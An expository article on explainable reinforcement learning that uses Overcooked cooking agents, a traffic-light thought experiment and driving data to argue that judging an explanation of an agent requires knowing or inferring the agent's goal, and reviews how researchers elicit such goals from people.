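# Human-inferred goals as a benchmark for explanations of AI agents

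## What does it mean to explain an AI agent, and what counts as its goal?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Part of it deals with agents, which are systems, such as self-driving cars or game-playing programs, that observe their surroundings and choose actions one after another. People tend to judge an explanation of an agent's behaviour by whether it fits the agent's goal. For example, "It stopped to let somebody cross" is a good explanation of a car's behaviour only if letting people cross is one of the car's goals. Many agents have no readable statement of their goal, so somebody has to supply one, usually by watching the agent, and people then judge the explanation against that guess.

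Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya have worked on this problem since 2024. Their main tool is the policy graph, a simplified map of an agent's behaviour that they build by counting what the agent did. Their main test case is a cooking game.

### An agent in a kitchen

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) made a small research version of the commercial video game Overcooked to study how well AI systems cooperate with people. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid of tiles. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving tile. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points, and they keep making soup until time runs out, typically after 400 timesteps.

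At every timestep, a cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. A cook who interacts with a dispenser picks up an onion or a dish. Interacting with a pot drops the onion in, and interacting with an empty counter puts down whatever the cook is carrying, so the partner can pick it up. Two cooks cannot stand on the same tile, so they easily block each other in a small kitchen.

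How to play well depends on the floor plan. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) trained agents on five layouts. "Simple" is a cramped room with a single pot. In "Random 0", a counter divides the kitchen. The cook on the left has the onions and dishes, and the cook on the right has the pots and the serving tile, so neither can deliver a soup alone. "Unident_s" also keeps the cooks apart, but the distances differ on the two sides, so it is worthwhile for one cook to specialise in cooking and the other in serving. In "Random 1" and "Random 3", both cooks must move through narrow corridors.

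The standard terms can be illustrated with the game. A *state* is everything that is true of the kitchen at one timestep, including where the cooks stand, what they hold, and what is in the pots and on the counters. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state. Because the rule may involve chance, researchers write it as P(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. They describe how the kitchen changes with P(s′ | a, s), the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. For one cook, this probability includes the effects of the partner's moves. A *reward function* assigns a score to what happens. Carroll and colleagues define it as R: S → ℝ, a rule that gives every state in the set S a real number. In reinforcement learning, a program plays many games and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per game.

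This kind of training usually stores the policy in a neural network. The cooks that Carroll and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning receive the kitchen as 20 grids of numbers, one for the cook's own position and others for things such as the dispensers and the objects on counters. The network turns these grids into a choice of action through several layers of arithmetic, no part of which is labelled "soup".

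### Causes and purposes

Suppose a cook walks away from a pot and picks up a dish. We could explain this by saying "because the pot was full" or "to serve the soup." The first explanation gives a condition that held before the action and triggered it. The second gives the action's purpose, which the cook may or may not go on to achieve.

The distinction goes back to Aristotle, whose scheme Miller (2018) describes in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how people explain things to one another. The question of why a pen contains ink has more than one answer. One is that somebody filled it, which is an efficient cause in Aristotle's scheme, and another is that pens are for writing, which is a final cause. Philosophers call explanations by final causes teleological. The Barcelona papers also use the word "telic", and "goal-based" is a plainer name for the same thing.

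An action can be explained by the conditions that allowed it or by its purpose, and both explanations can be true. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) observe that a chef who is asked about a pot on the hob will say that there is going to be pasta carbonara and the pasta has to cook, rather than mention the water in the pot or the hob being free. One purpose explains a long string of actions, and the listener can ask for any missing detail. In *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness*, Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent that explains a move upwards with "Because I wanted a sponge" and, only if asked, adds that the sponges are up there.

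Explaining an action by its purpose also commits the explainer to more than explaining it by its trigger. Miller repeats an example from the psychology of explanation: Romeo will climb or knock down a wall that stands between him and Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn to a magnet stop at the wall. An agent with a goal changes its means to suit the circumstances while pursuing the same end. So the claim that the cook took a dish *in order to serve soup* predicts behavior in kitchens nobody has observed yet. If the dishes are moved to another corner, for example, the cook should go there. "The pot was full" does not predict this. Goal-based explanations are therefore more informative, but they can be false in more ways.

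### What an outsider can see

Some agents have goals that nobody has to guess. In the belief-desire-intention architecture, a design from the early 1990s, programmers write an agent's goals and plans into it as explicit rules, which an explanation can quote. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* contrasts these systems with opaque agents, whose policy is either private or too complex for a person to follow, as with a deep neural network. An outside auditor of an opaque agent depends on what its developers choose to publish and often does not know even the reward function. Beyond that, the auditor has only a record of the agent's behaviour, which shows each state, the action the agent took and the state that followed.

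A record of an agent's behaviour rarely fits only one goal. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a self-driving car that is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in. The car brakes hard and stops. It could have slowed down gently, or kept its speed because it expected the other driver to give way, and neither would have been absurd. Most onlookers would say that the car put safety before the lane change. They may well be right, but a car that stops for every sudden movement, dangerous or harmless, would have behaved the same way here. Montese, who works in the Barcelona group, still considers it hard to explain an agent from its observed behaviour alone.

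Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cleaning robot that stops cleaning and drives off. An onlooker concludes that its battery is low and that it is going to recharge, because a person would do roughly the same in its place, and people see purposes even in moving triangles. The researchers consider such guessing workable, since people evolved to interpret and coordinate with one another this way, but also dangerous, because it "may be inaccurate and risks self-deception and harm".

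### Four things called the agent's goal

The word "goal" adds its own confusion, because people use it for at least four different things.

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to do. In Overcooked, it is to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that adapt to new partners, likewise instructs human players to serve as many orders as they can before the level ends.

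The *reward function* is not the same as the intended goal, although it looks like that goal in numerical form, at 20 points per soup. To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues gave their agents extra reward for putting an onion into a pot, picking up a dish while soup was cooking and lifting soup out with a dish. They reduced these bonuses steadily to zero as training went on. Early in training, an agent that filled pots but never served soup would therefore have earned reward, although no designer wanted such an agent.

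The score also doesn't establish what a player wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses a version of the game that also has tomatoes, and considers a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes, even when onion soup is the better choice under the reward function. An AI partner whose training had not prepared it for such a preference ignored the person's moves towards tomatoes, and the pair made soups of mixed onions and tomatoes, which were worth nothing.

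The *hypothesised goal* is what an observer believes the agent is trying to do. The policy-graph papers call it a "desire", which suggests something inside the agent, but the term refers to an outside observer's guess. In 2024, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues guessed that an agent in Overcooked might be trying to serve soup, start filling an empty pot, or add onions to a pot that already had some. HPAI-BSC, the group behind the software, explains on its project page that the method does not assume the agent itself keeps track of any of these goals.

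The remaining sense is the *learned goal*, which is what the trained agent in fact pursues, if it pursues anything. The 2025 paper cautions that not all agents have explicit intentions. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* denies that AI systems have beliefs, desires or intentions, because they lack consciousness, but recommends that people reason about them as if they had such states. The term can be used without settling that question. In a modest sense, a cook has learnt the goal of serving soup if its policy gets soup to the serving tile from many different starting points, and by another route when the usual one is blocked. According to Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, a desire that really shows in an agent's behaviour often comes from the design, whether from a rule in the program, the reward function, or a statistical bias in the training data. Designers choose only some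 of these on purpose. *Ladder of intentions* (Gimenez-Abalos, Tormos and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, therefore presents a framework that separates what the designer gave an agent from what the agent learnt.

One cooking agent from the 2024 experiments shows how these meanings can differ. The agent worked on the right-hand side of Random 0, next to a partner that imitated human play. Late in a recorded game, it stood beside the serving tile with soup in its hands. The designers wanted the soup served, the reward function rewarded serving it, and the observers had listed "serve soup" as a hypothesised goal. The agent did not serve it, but kept turning around and interacting with a counter that held an onion, which it could not pick up because its hands were full.

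Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that the agent had learnt to keep the counter free of onions. A crowded counter leaves the partner no room to pass plates across, and without plates no soup reaches the serving tile. If they are right, the agent had learnt a means to the intended goal and kept pursuing it where it no longer helped. But the goal they suggest is also a hypothesis, based on one stretch of one game. They also think that the agent had never before held soup while an onion lay on the counter. Another possible explanation is therefore that the network's output served no goal, because training had not covered that state.

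### Truth to the agent and usefulness to the listener

The Barcelona paper takes its standards for a good explanation of the stuck cook from the philosopher Paul Grice, who in 1975 described the rules that people follow when they cooperate in conversation. Grice sorted them into four maxims: speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), say as much as the listener needs and no more (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear and orderly (manner).

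Grice was writing about conversation in general. Applying his ideas to explanation assumes that explaining is something one person does for another, and Miller reports an experiment that supports this assumption. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a fight at school, and asked them to explain the assault to somebody else. Some listeners already knew about George, some knew about the circumstances of the fight, and some knew about neither. The participants adjusted their explanations to the listener, choosing causes they thought the listener had not heard of. The facts of the case were the same each time, so whether an explanation is good depends on the *explainee*, the person receiving it, as well as on the facts.

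The Barcelona group turns two of the four maxims into measures. Quality becomes "reliability", which is whether the explanation is true to the agent and depends only on the explainer. Manner becomes "interpretability", which is how much of the behaviour the explainee can understand and use. The two conflict. The most faithful explanation of a cook in Overcooked would be a complete breakdown of its program, but an ordinary observer would learn nothing from it. "It makes soup" is clear, but it is false whenever the cook is idle, blocked or busy with an onion on the counter. Every simplification that helps the explainee leaves out something the agent does, and the omission will eventually matter.

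Asking people whether an explanation satisfies them would not resolve the conflict, because they can be satisfied with a wrong one. Miller notes that when the aim is to win someone's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause. Such an explanation may suit whoever deploys the system, but it doesn't help an auditor, who needs to know what the agent will do next.

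Checking a goal-based explanation against the agent is hard without some idea of what the agent is after. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2024) note that in their setting this insight has to come from outside observers, and that it "may be biased or outright wrong". An observer who is certain that the stuck cook is trying to serve soup will accept "it is getting into position to serve" and dismiss "it is clearing the counter". If the authors' guess about the onions is correct, that observer has accepted a false explanation and dismissed the true one. The evaluation would not reveal the mistake, because the accepted explanation and the goal used to judge it share the same error. The authors conclude that both the policy graph and the guessed goals have to be evaluated.

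## Why does judging an explanation require knowing the agent's goal?

An observer's wrong guess about an agent's goal can spoil an evaluation of explanations. Measures that don't depend on a goal avoid this problem and catch real faults, but they cannot tell a harmless simplification from a harmful one. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) reports that the field overwhelmingly prefers measures of this kind, namely performance and fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the agent does.

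### Measures that leave the goal out

Many explanations of an agent are copies, meaning simpler policies that imitate the agent and that a person can read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and lists 34 that build such copies, for instance as decision trees or graphs. A policy graph also yields a copy. At each timestep, the copy finds the simplified state that matches the situation and picks an action at random, weighted by how often the original agent took each action in that state.

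The simplest test of a copy of an agent is how often it agrees with the original. *ReShap* (2026), a method for making readable copies of game-playing agents, scores fidelity as the percentage of states in which both policies choose the same action, so every state counts equally. But a copy that agrees in 99 states out of 100 may be nearly perfect or useless, depending on whether a wrong move in the remaining state loses the game.

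*Action entropy* measures how uncertain the agent's next action remains once we know the simplified state. For a state s it is

H(s) = −Σ P(a | s) log₂ P(a | s),

summed over the actions a. The result is 0 bits if the agent always does the same thing in that state, and log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits if it chooses among six actions with equal probability. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues average it over the whole graph, weighting each state by how often the agent is in it. A low average means that the graph predicts most actions well. Rare states hardly affect it, however important they are.

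*Loss of score* is the original agent's average total reward minus the copy's when the copy plays in its place. The rationale is that an explanation should mention whatever the agent needs to know to act well. If the copy still plays well, the simplified states have probably kept that information. But two cooks can deliver the same number of soups through different habits, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat a copy that outscores its original as a warning that the graph has captured some other policy. The measure also needs a reward function, so although no observer has to guess a goal, it still depends on the goal the designers put into numbers.

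In *next-action prediction*, people see a state and an explanation and choose the agent's next action from a list. Their accuracy is the explanation's score. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people trained in reinforcement learning inferred the actions of a decision tree that imitated a Ms. Pac-Man player. Gyevnar and Towers consider such tests easy to run and check, but point out that the answer may be easy to guess and that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. In their example, a soldier in a small computer game moves north to protect a villager from a skeleton. A participant who thinks the soldier only wants to kill skeletons could also answer "north" and be marked correct. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025),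 people who were told an agent's next action outright picked its goal from four options 28.7% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

A stricter test uses situations that the explanation did not cover. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), a language model reads an explanation and uses it to make five predictions about what the agent would do if the state were slightly different. The researchers then edit the state, run the agent and count the correct predictions. This exposes explanations that fit only the original case. However, an explanation that makes a few simple claims may face easier tests than one that describes the agent's policy broadly, and a trivial prediction counts as much as an important one.

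Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wants measures that do not depend on users' opinions at all. He worries that researchers build user studies that confirm the value of a poor explanation, and proposes four quantities instead:

- **D** is the difference in performance between the opaque system and the best transparent model. If an opaque system finds cancer in scans with 99.5% accuracy and a transparent one reaches 95.5%, the difference is 0.04, and the designers must decide whether that is worth the loss of transparency.
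- **R** is a penalty for the number of rules in the explanation, λ × (rules − c), where λ is the price of a rule and c is the number of rules that cost nothing. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, an explanation with five rules loses 0.02.
- **F** is the same kind of penalty for the number of input features. Rosenfeld suggests that about seven might be free.
- **S** penalises instability. The researcher slightly resamples the data, generates the explanation again, and charges λ × (1 − similarity).

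Rosenfeld argues that these measures cannot suffer from confirmation bias, because they do not depend on the task or the method of explanation. But that independence also means that R, F and S can fail to penalize a false explanation. "It makes soup" is a single rule that never changes, so it incurs none of the three penalties, even if the cook is wandering about at random. D could show that the explanation is wrong, but only if someone can say what good performance is. That is easy for cancer scans, which have right answers, and harder for an agent whose purpose nobody has stated.

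Newer work still follows this pattern. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) scores written rules on their length, the share of states that no rule covers, how accurately they match the agent's recorded actions, and the reward a player earns by following them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) offers "objective, user-independent" measures, including how well the learned rules fit the agent's behaviour.

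### The traffic light

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2024) imagine an agent in front of a traffic light that is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%, whatever the agent does. The agent can go up, left, down or right. Going up on green earns a reward, going up on red brings a penalty, and nothing else is rewarded or penalized. The agent always goes up on green and left on yellow. On red it picks left, down or right with equal probability. It collects every reward and avoids every penalty, so its policy is optimal.

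Suppose two people each draw a two-state policy graph of this agent. One graph, "green or not", merges red with yellow, and the other, "red or not", merges green with yellow. The graphs' average action entropies follow from the stated probabilities.

*Green or not.* On green the agent always goes up, which gives 0 bits. The merged state covers 95% of the time. In it the agent goes left with probability (0.50 + 0.15) / 0.95 ≈ 0.684, where 0.15 is a third of the time spent on red, and goes down or right with probability 0.15 / 0.95 ≈ 0.158 each. The entropy of that state is about 1.216 bits, so the average is

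0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1.216 ≈ 1.155 bits.

*Red or not.* On red there are three equally likely actions, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The merged state covers 55% of the time. In it the agent goes left with probability 0.50 / 0.55 ≈ 0.909 and up with probability 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.091, for an entropy of about 0.440 bits. The average is

0.45 × 1.585 + 0.55 × 0.440 ≈ 0.955 bits.

The paper gives 0.89 and 0.71 bits instead. These figures do not follow from its probabilities (0.71 is the red state's contribution alone), but the order is the same, so "red or not" is the better graph by action entropy.

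"Red or not" is a much worse guide to this agent than "green or not". A copy of the agent based on "green or not" goes up on every green light. A copy based on "red or not" cannot tell green from yellow, so it goes up on only one green light in eleven and turns left on the other ten. In a thousand lights, about 50 of them green, the "green or not" copy collects about 50 rewards and the "red or not" copy four or five. Entropy still favours "red or not" because the agent's varied actions on red add many bits, even though the variation does no harm, while green lights are too rare to add much.

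The other goal-free measures do little better. If both copies draw their actions at random from their graphs, the "red or not" copy matches the agent's action 61% of the time and the "green or not" copy 54%. A person who used the graphs to predict the most likely next action would be right 70% of the time with "green or not" and 65% with "red or not", but that five-point gap gives no sign that the "red or not" graph has lost ten elevenths of the reward. Rosenfeld's R and F are the same for both graphs, since each has two rules and one yes-or-no feature.

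Some researchers average the entropy over states without weighting them by frequency. This ranks the graphs correctly here, at 0.61 bits for "green or not" against 1.01, because the state that matters happens to be rare. Where the rare states are trivial, an unweighted average would give them too much weight.

The problem also arises with real data. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) builds policy graphs from 830 short driving scenes in nuScenes, a public dataset. The dataset's maps show where the traffic lights are but not their colour, so the graphs don't distinguish red lights from green ones. To define the goal of stopping at a light, the paper has to assume that every light is red. A car that rightly drives through a green light then appears to be failing to pursue that goal.

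### Copies of cooks

Loss of score ranked the two traffic-light graphs correctly, but its results for the cooks in Overcooked are less reassuring. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues made copies of the cooks with four discretisers, which are sets of rules for simplifying a full state. The simplest records what the cook holds, the state of the pots, and the next move towards each kind of item. The others add what the partner holds, where the partner stands, or both.

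The paper's formula subtracts the copy's score from the original's, but the signs in its table seem to be reversed. For one pair that scored 107.99, the printed difference is −107.99, which fits a copy that scored zero. If the signs are read that way, the copies' scores changed as follows.

| Cook and kitchen | Pair's score with the original cook | Simplest description | Adding what the partner holds | Adding where the partner stands | Adding both |
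|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook trained with a human-like partner, Simple | 251.26 | 60.96 lower | 34.66 lower | 25.26 lower | 7.36 lower |
| Cook trained with a human-like partner, Random 0 | 107.99 | 107.99 lower | 107.99 lower | 0.61 higher | 8.61 higher |
| Random cook, Simple | 21.55 | 0.69 higher | 0.17 lower | 0.05 lower | 0.98 higher |
| Random cook, Random 0 | 7.61 | 0.23 lower | 0.04 lower | 0.76 lower | 0.07 lower |
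| Random cook, Unident_s | 4.30 | 0.10 lower | 0.23 lower | 0.05 lower | 0.57 higher |

The random cook picks its actions blindly, and replacing it with a copy lowers the score very little. This is partly because the pair scored only between 4 and 22 points, and only the partner had any skill. But the result would be much the same if the scores were higher, because a copy of a random cook also acts randomly, whichever details the graph keeps or drops. The small loss of score correctly shows that the copy is a good stand-in. But the cook's moves have no purpose, so the small loss doesn't mean that anyone can explain what they are for.

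The random cook can be identified by its action entropy of 2.54 to 2.58 bits, which is close to the maximum for six actions. But high entropy doesn't prove that an agent lacks a goal, because the traffic-light agent acts at random on red and is still optimal.

For the cook in Random 0, the one that got stuck holding soup, the two measures rank the graphs in opposite orders. Adding what the partner holds gives an action entropy of 1.57 bits, and adding where the partner stands gives 1.65. The first graph is therefore better by entropy, even though its copy never earned a point and the second graph's copy matched the original. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues see some correlation between entropy and loss of score across their agents, but call the results inconclusive because the score differences vary so much.

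The score also measures the pair's performance rather than the cook's. In Unident_s, the cook trained with a human-like partner had learnt nothing useful, and the partner did all the work. When copies replaced that cook, the pair still scored almost nine tenths of its original 102 points.

### Which decisions matter

Loss of score worked well in the traffic light example because it used the reward, which made green important. If the agent were rewarded for going left on yellow instead, its behaviour would still be optimal, and the graphs and their entropies would not change. But "red or not" would be the better graph, because its copy goes left on 91% of yellow lights, compared with 68% for the other graph's copy. A measure computed only from the behaviour and the graphs gives the same ranking under both rewards, so it must be wrong under one of them.

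We need to know the agent's goal mainly to judge what an explanation can safely leave out. Whether it can omit the distinction between two situations depends on the consequences of confusing them, and whether those consequences matter depends on what the agent is supposed to achieve or is trying to achieve. Entropy and fidelity don't take the goal into account, so their measure of importance has to be something else, usually how often a situation occurs.

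Researchers have tried to identify an agent's important decisions from its behaviour alone. *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations* (2024) follows an earlier proposal that critical states are those in which the policy strongly prefers one action. *CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, relies on the opposite pattern, in which action entropy is higher in the states where the choice matters most because several options look plausible. Each pattern may hold for the agents studied, but neither works at the traffic light. The agent there is completely predictable on yellow, where its choice has no consequences, and unpredictable on red, where one of the four actions brings a penalty.

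Defining importance by consequences avoids the contradiction. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of Pong, a video game of table tennis. Moving the paddle up or down may not change the expected reward while the ball is far away, but a wrong move can lose the point when the ball is close. This definition requires a reward function, however, and an auditor without one must get a goal from elsewhere. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues prefer to get it from people rather than statistics. They argue that goals extracted from low entropy or criticality may rest on spurious correlations, and that the person receiving the explanation would still have to work out why anyone would want those goals.

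### What a goal costs, and when nobody needs one

An observer who wrongly believed that the traffic-light agent wanted to turn left on yellow would choose the "red or not" graph and see nothing wrong with it. The graphs' entropies, 1.155 and 0.955 bits, don't depend on what anyone believes about the agent, and a large difference between two graphs can reveal a bad description before anyone has proposed a goal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say such measures offer "direct, unbiased insight" into a graph's structure. They advise using both these and goal-based measures, and relying more on the goal-based ones as the graph improves, because an early list of guessed goals can steer the design towards a poor description. In their 2025 conference paper, they report only goal-based results for the graphs, namely how much of the behaviour the guessed goals account for and how reliably the agent fulfils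 them.

Goal-free measures also depend partly on guesses. A person writes the discretiser, and the 2024 paper recommends writing it alongside the list of guessed goals, because a goal can't be tested if the simplified states can't express it. The entropy of a cook's actions therefore measures uncertainty relative to pots, dishes and the serving tile, which someone chose because they expected the cook to make soup.

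Some explanations can be judged without knowing the agent's goal. Suppose a self-driving car brakes on an empty road, and an engineer suspects a sensor. The explanation "the front camera reported a pedestrian" is a claim about a cause. The engineer can test it by removing the pedestrian from the recorded input, running the policy again and seeing whether the car still brakes. Gyevnar and Towers describe a similar test for people, in which participants have to identify a change to the state that would make the agent act differently. They count investigating faults among the main uses of explanations. The engineer in this case is looking for the mechanical factor behind the braking, even though Montese and colleagues object that most methods for explaining self-driving cars find such factors and miss the motive.

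A goal-based explanation could even hide the fault. "It braked to let somebody cross" fits the car's goal and may describe its policy correctly, although nobody was there. To find the error, the engineer has to compare the camera's output with the road, which requires a standard for camera accuracy but not knowledge of the car's goal. The engineer does need to know the goal to decide what to repair, because braking for an unclear shape may be a defect in a car meant to keep traffic moving and a sensible precaution in one meant to protect pedestrians.

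## How do researchers get people to state an agent's goals?

When researchers can't determine an agent's goal directly, they can have people watch the agent and either state its goal in their own words or choose one from a list. Researchers can also write the goal themselves, take it from a rulebook, or ask the designer, though all five methods have drawbacks.

### Free description

The most open-ended method is to show people the agent and record what they say. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used this method with an agent that was still learning. Nine people, five of them students who had encountered reinforcement learning before, watched videos of FrozenLake, a computer game in which a figure crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal tile without falling into a hole. They imagined being the agent's teacher but could not intervene. They talked aloud as they watched,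 prompted by questions about what was going on in the agent's "brain" and why it was doing what it was doing.

Hilpert and colleagues found four themes in the 264 statements from the interviews. Fifty statements were about how the agent made decisions, 36 about what it knew, 23 about its goals and 18 about how it learned. Other statements, such as those about the agent's feelings, were on subjects too rare to form a theme.

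Fewer than one in eleven statements was about a goal, although one of the two questions asked why the agent acted as it did. This does not show that people seldom see goals in agents, because participants were instructed to report on the learning process rather than the behaviour. The figure also depends mainly on one researcher's interpretation of the transcripts, which colleagues then reviewed, and some statements are ambiguous. For example, one participant said "It is trying to avoid the ice", presumably meaning the holes, since ice is the floor in FrozenLake.

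The procedure also affects the answers. Participants who saw the learning process in six short clips made about three times as many statements as those who saw two full-length videos. Hilpert and colleagues also concede that asking about a brain may have encouraged people to answer in mental terms.

In a follow-up with 34 people, the researchers replaced the figure with a cleaning robot, added a robot arm that pushes medicine across a table, and asked directly what goals each robot had. But the participants had already read a briefing on the robots' objectives and rewards, so their answers don't show whether people can work out a goal by watching. The answers still varied. Besides finishing the task, people mentioned speed, safety and learning the layout of the room, and one doubted that the robot had "any idea of a goal in mind".

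People also talk about goals when they explain what self-driving cars do. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), participants explained short video clips, often by attributing goals and beliefs to the vehicle. Their explanations seemed as purposeful for autonomous vehicles as for human drivers. The paper acknowledges that people may find such language convenient without believing that machines have minds. For example, someone who says "it wants to turn left" may only be predicting a left turn.

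### Lists, ratings and probabilities

Free answers are hard to compare, so many researchers supply the candidate goals. In the goal-identification test by Towers and colleagues, participants chose one of four goals. A fixed list makes scoring easy, but a participant who thinks the agent is exploring, or has no goal, can say so only if the list includes that option.

Choosing only one goal also hides uncertainty. *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer* (da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues, 2025) concerns planetary rovers that collect rock and soil for one of six possible missions. In one scenario, a goal recogniser (a program that infers goals from actions) gave Mission 2 a probability of 23.7% and Mission 6 22.5%. Reporting only Mission 2 would have hidden how close the two were.

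The 141 participants in that study instead rated every mission on a seven-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", after seeing nine to eleven of the 20 actions that a mission takes. They rated the missions first without the program's prediction and then with it. Participants tended to stick with the program's prediction even when an explanation revealed its flaws, so researchers who want people's own guesses have to collect them before showing any others.

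In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024), 36 participants watched 18 clips of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes to storage locations. Each clip stopped before the player had finished. The participants rated each possible goal from one to five and explained their ratings. One participant expected the player to push a box down because the player had moved to the tile above it. When two observers disagree, explanations like this can show whether they noticed different moves or interpreted the same move differently.

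Ratings are not probabilities, but researchers can convert them by dividing each rating by the total. Ratings of 6, 6 and 3 for three goals become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The conversion assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. It also means that raising one goal's probability lowers the others', since probabilities must add up to one. Montese objects that current methods for explaining agents by their purposes assume a single goal or look for the most probable ones. A self-driving car may intend to change lanes and to stay safe at the same time. An observer who is sure of both goals can give each the top rating, but converting those two ratings gives each goal a probability of 0.5, as if the observer were unsure which one the car had.

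### Researchers, rulebooks and designers

In the policy-graph experiments with Overcooked, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues proposed the goals themselves instead of asking outside observers. They put themselves in the explainee's place, watched the agents, and wrote down goals that seemed plausible. This is quick, and it produces goals that fit the method. But the researchers also knew how the agents had been trained and that only delivered soup earned a reward in the 2025 experiments, and an outside auditor may know neither. The researchers acknowledge that adapting the explanations to what people want may require human studies, which they left out of that paper.

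In the 2024 paper, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that anyone, expert or not, can propose a discretiser for the agent's states. They think experts will guess sooner which features matter and non-experts will need more rounds of revision.

Researchers can also derive goals from rules such as traffic laws, because a rule specifies a situation and how to act in it. Montese and colleagues did this for driving data, with goals such as braking or stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Nobody has to guess the car's goals, and two people who start from the same rule should write similar ones. However, the rule describes what a car ought to do, which may not be what this car has learnt to do, and it doesn't cover where the car is going.

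A designer can state the intended goal directly and may also know the reward function, but an auditor needs the designer's cooperation to learn either. The designer's answer may also be too coarse. A designer of the 2025 cooks could truthfully have said "deliver soup" without mentioning that some of the cooks specialised in filling pots. The answer may even be wrong about the agent, as seems to be the case for the cook that stood beside the serving tile holding soup. In the *Ladder of intentions* framework, as Montese describes it, the designer's intentions are at the top and the agent's action is at the bottom, with its priorities, desires and policy in between. The agent can depart from the designer's wishes at any of these levels.

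An observer can ask a person what their goal is. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that infers its human partner's goal from what the partner does and says. The robot asks a clarifying question when the information it expects to gain is worth the interruption. The cooks in Overcooked only move, wait and interact, so an observer cannot ask them about their goals.

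### From a guess to states and actions

"It wants to deliver soup" cannot be checked against a record of behaviour until somebody decides what counts as delivering soup. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues write a hypothesised goal d as a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩. S_d is the set of simplified states in which the agent could fulfil the goal immediately, and a_d is the action that would fulfil it. For soup, the pair is:

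- **S_d:** every state in which the cook holds soup and has the serving tile directly in front of it.
- **a_d:** interact.

With this definition, a program can search the record for every timestep at which the cook could have delivered soup and every timestep at which it did. The definition specifies only what would count as success and contains nothing that corresponds to "wants".

This form leaves out much of what participants said in the goal statements that Hilpert and colleagues quote from their first study. One participant thought the agent wanted to avoid the holes, but the agent achieves that by never entering one, not by taking a particular action in a particular state. Another thought the agent wanted to cross the grid as quickly as possible. The form can express reaching the goal tile but not the speed, since a slow route and a fast one can end with the same state and action. A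 third thought the agent wanted "to explore and understand the environment", which the form could express only if the simplified states recorded what the agent had already explored.

The 2024 paper describes several other kinds of goal. An agent may try to maintain a condition, such as keeping a rod upright on a moving cart in the Cartpole task. It may also try to bring about a particular change, such as crossing a finish line, or to avoid certain states. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concentrate on goals that an action fulfils because, they argue, a good choice of simplified states can turn many other goals into this kind, and the method is easy to extend to the rest. In their 2025 paper, they still leave goals of maintaining a condition for future work. Montese and colleagues handle avoidance by defining the forbidden conduct as a goal, such as driving past a stop sign without braking,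 which a careful driver should rarely appear to pursue.

The discretiser restricts the choice further. The 2025 paper's discretiser classifies a pot as empty, holding one or two onions, holding three, or containing finished soup. It does not distinguish one onion from two, so nobody can define the goal of adding the last onion.

It also has no entry for what is lying on the counters, only for the next move towards an onion. This makes it hard to define the goal of the cook that may have been trying to keep the counter clear. The closest available definition is probably "hands empty, onion within reach, interact", but that also fits a cook that wants an onion for the pot, so no test based on it could separate the two goals.

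Adding more detail has a price. In a kitchen with one pot, the 2025 discretiser combines four possibilities for what the cook holds, four for the pot, six for the next move towards each of five things, four for what the partner holds and eight for the partner's direction:

4 × 4 × 6⁵ × 4 × 8 = 3,981,312.

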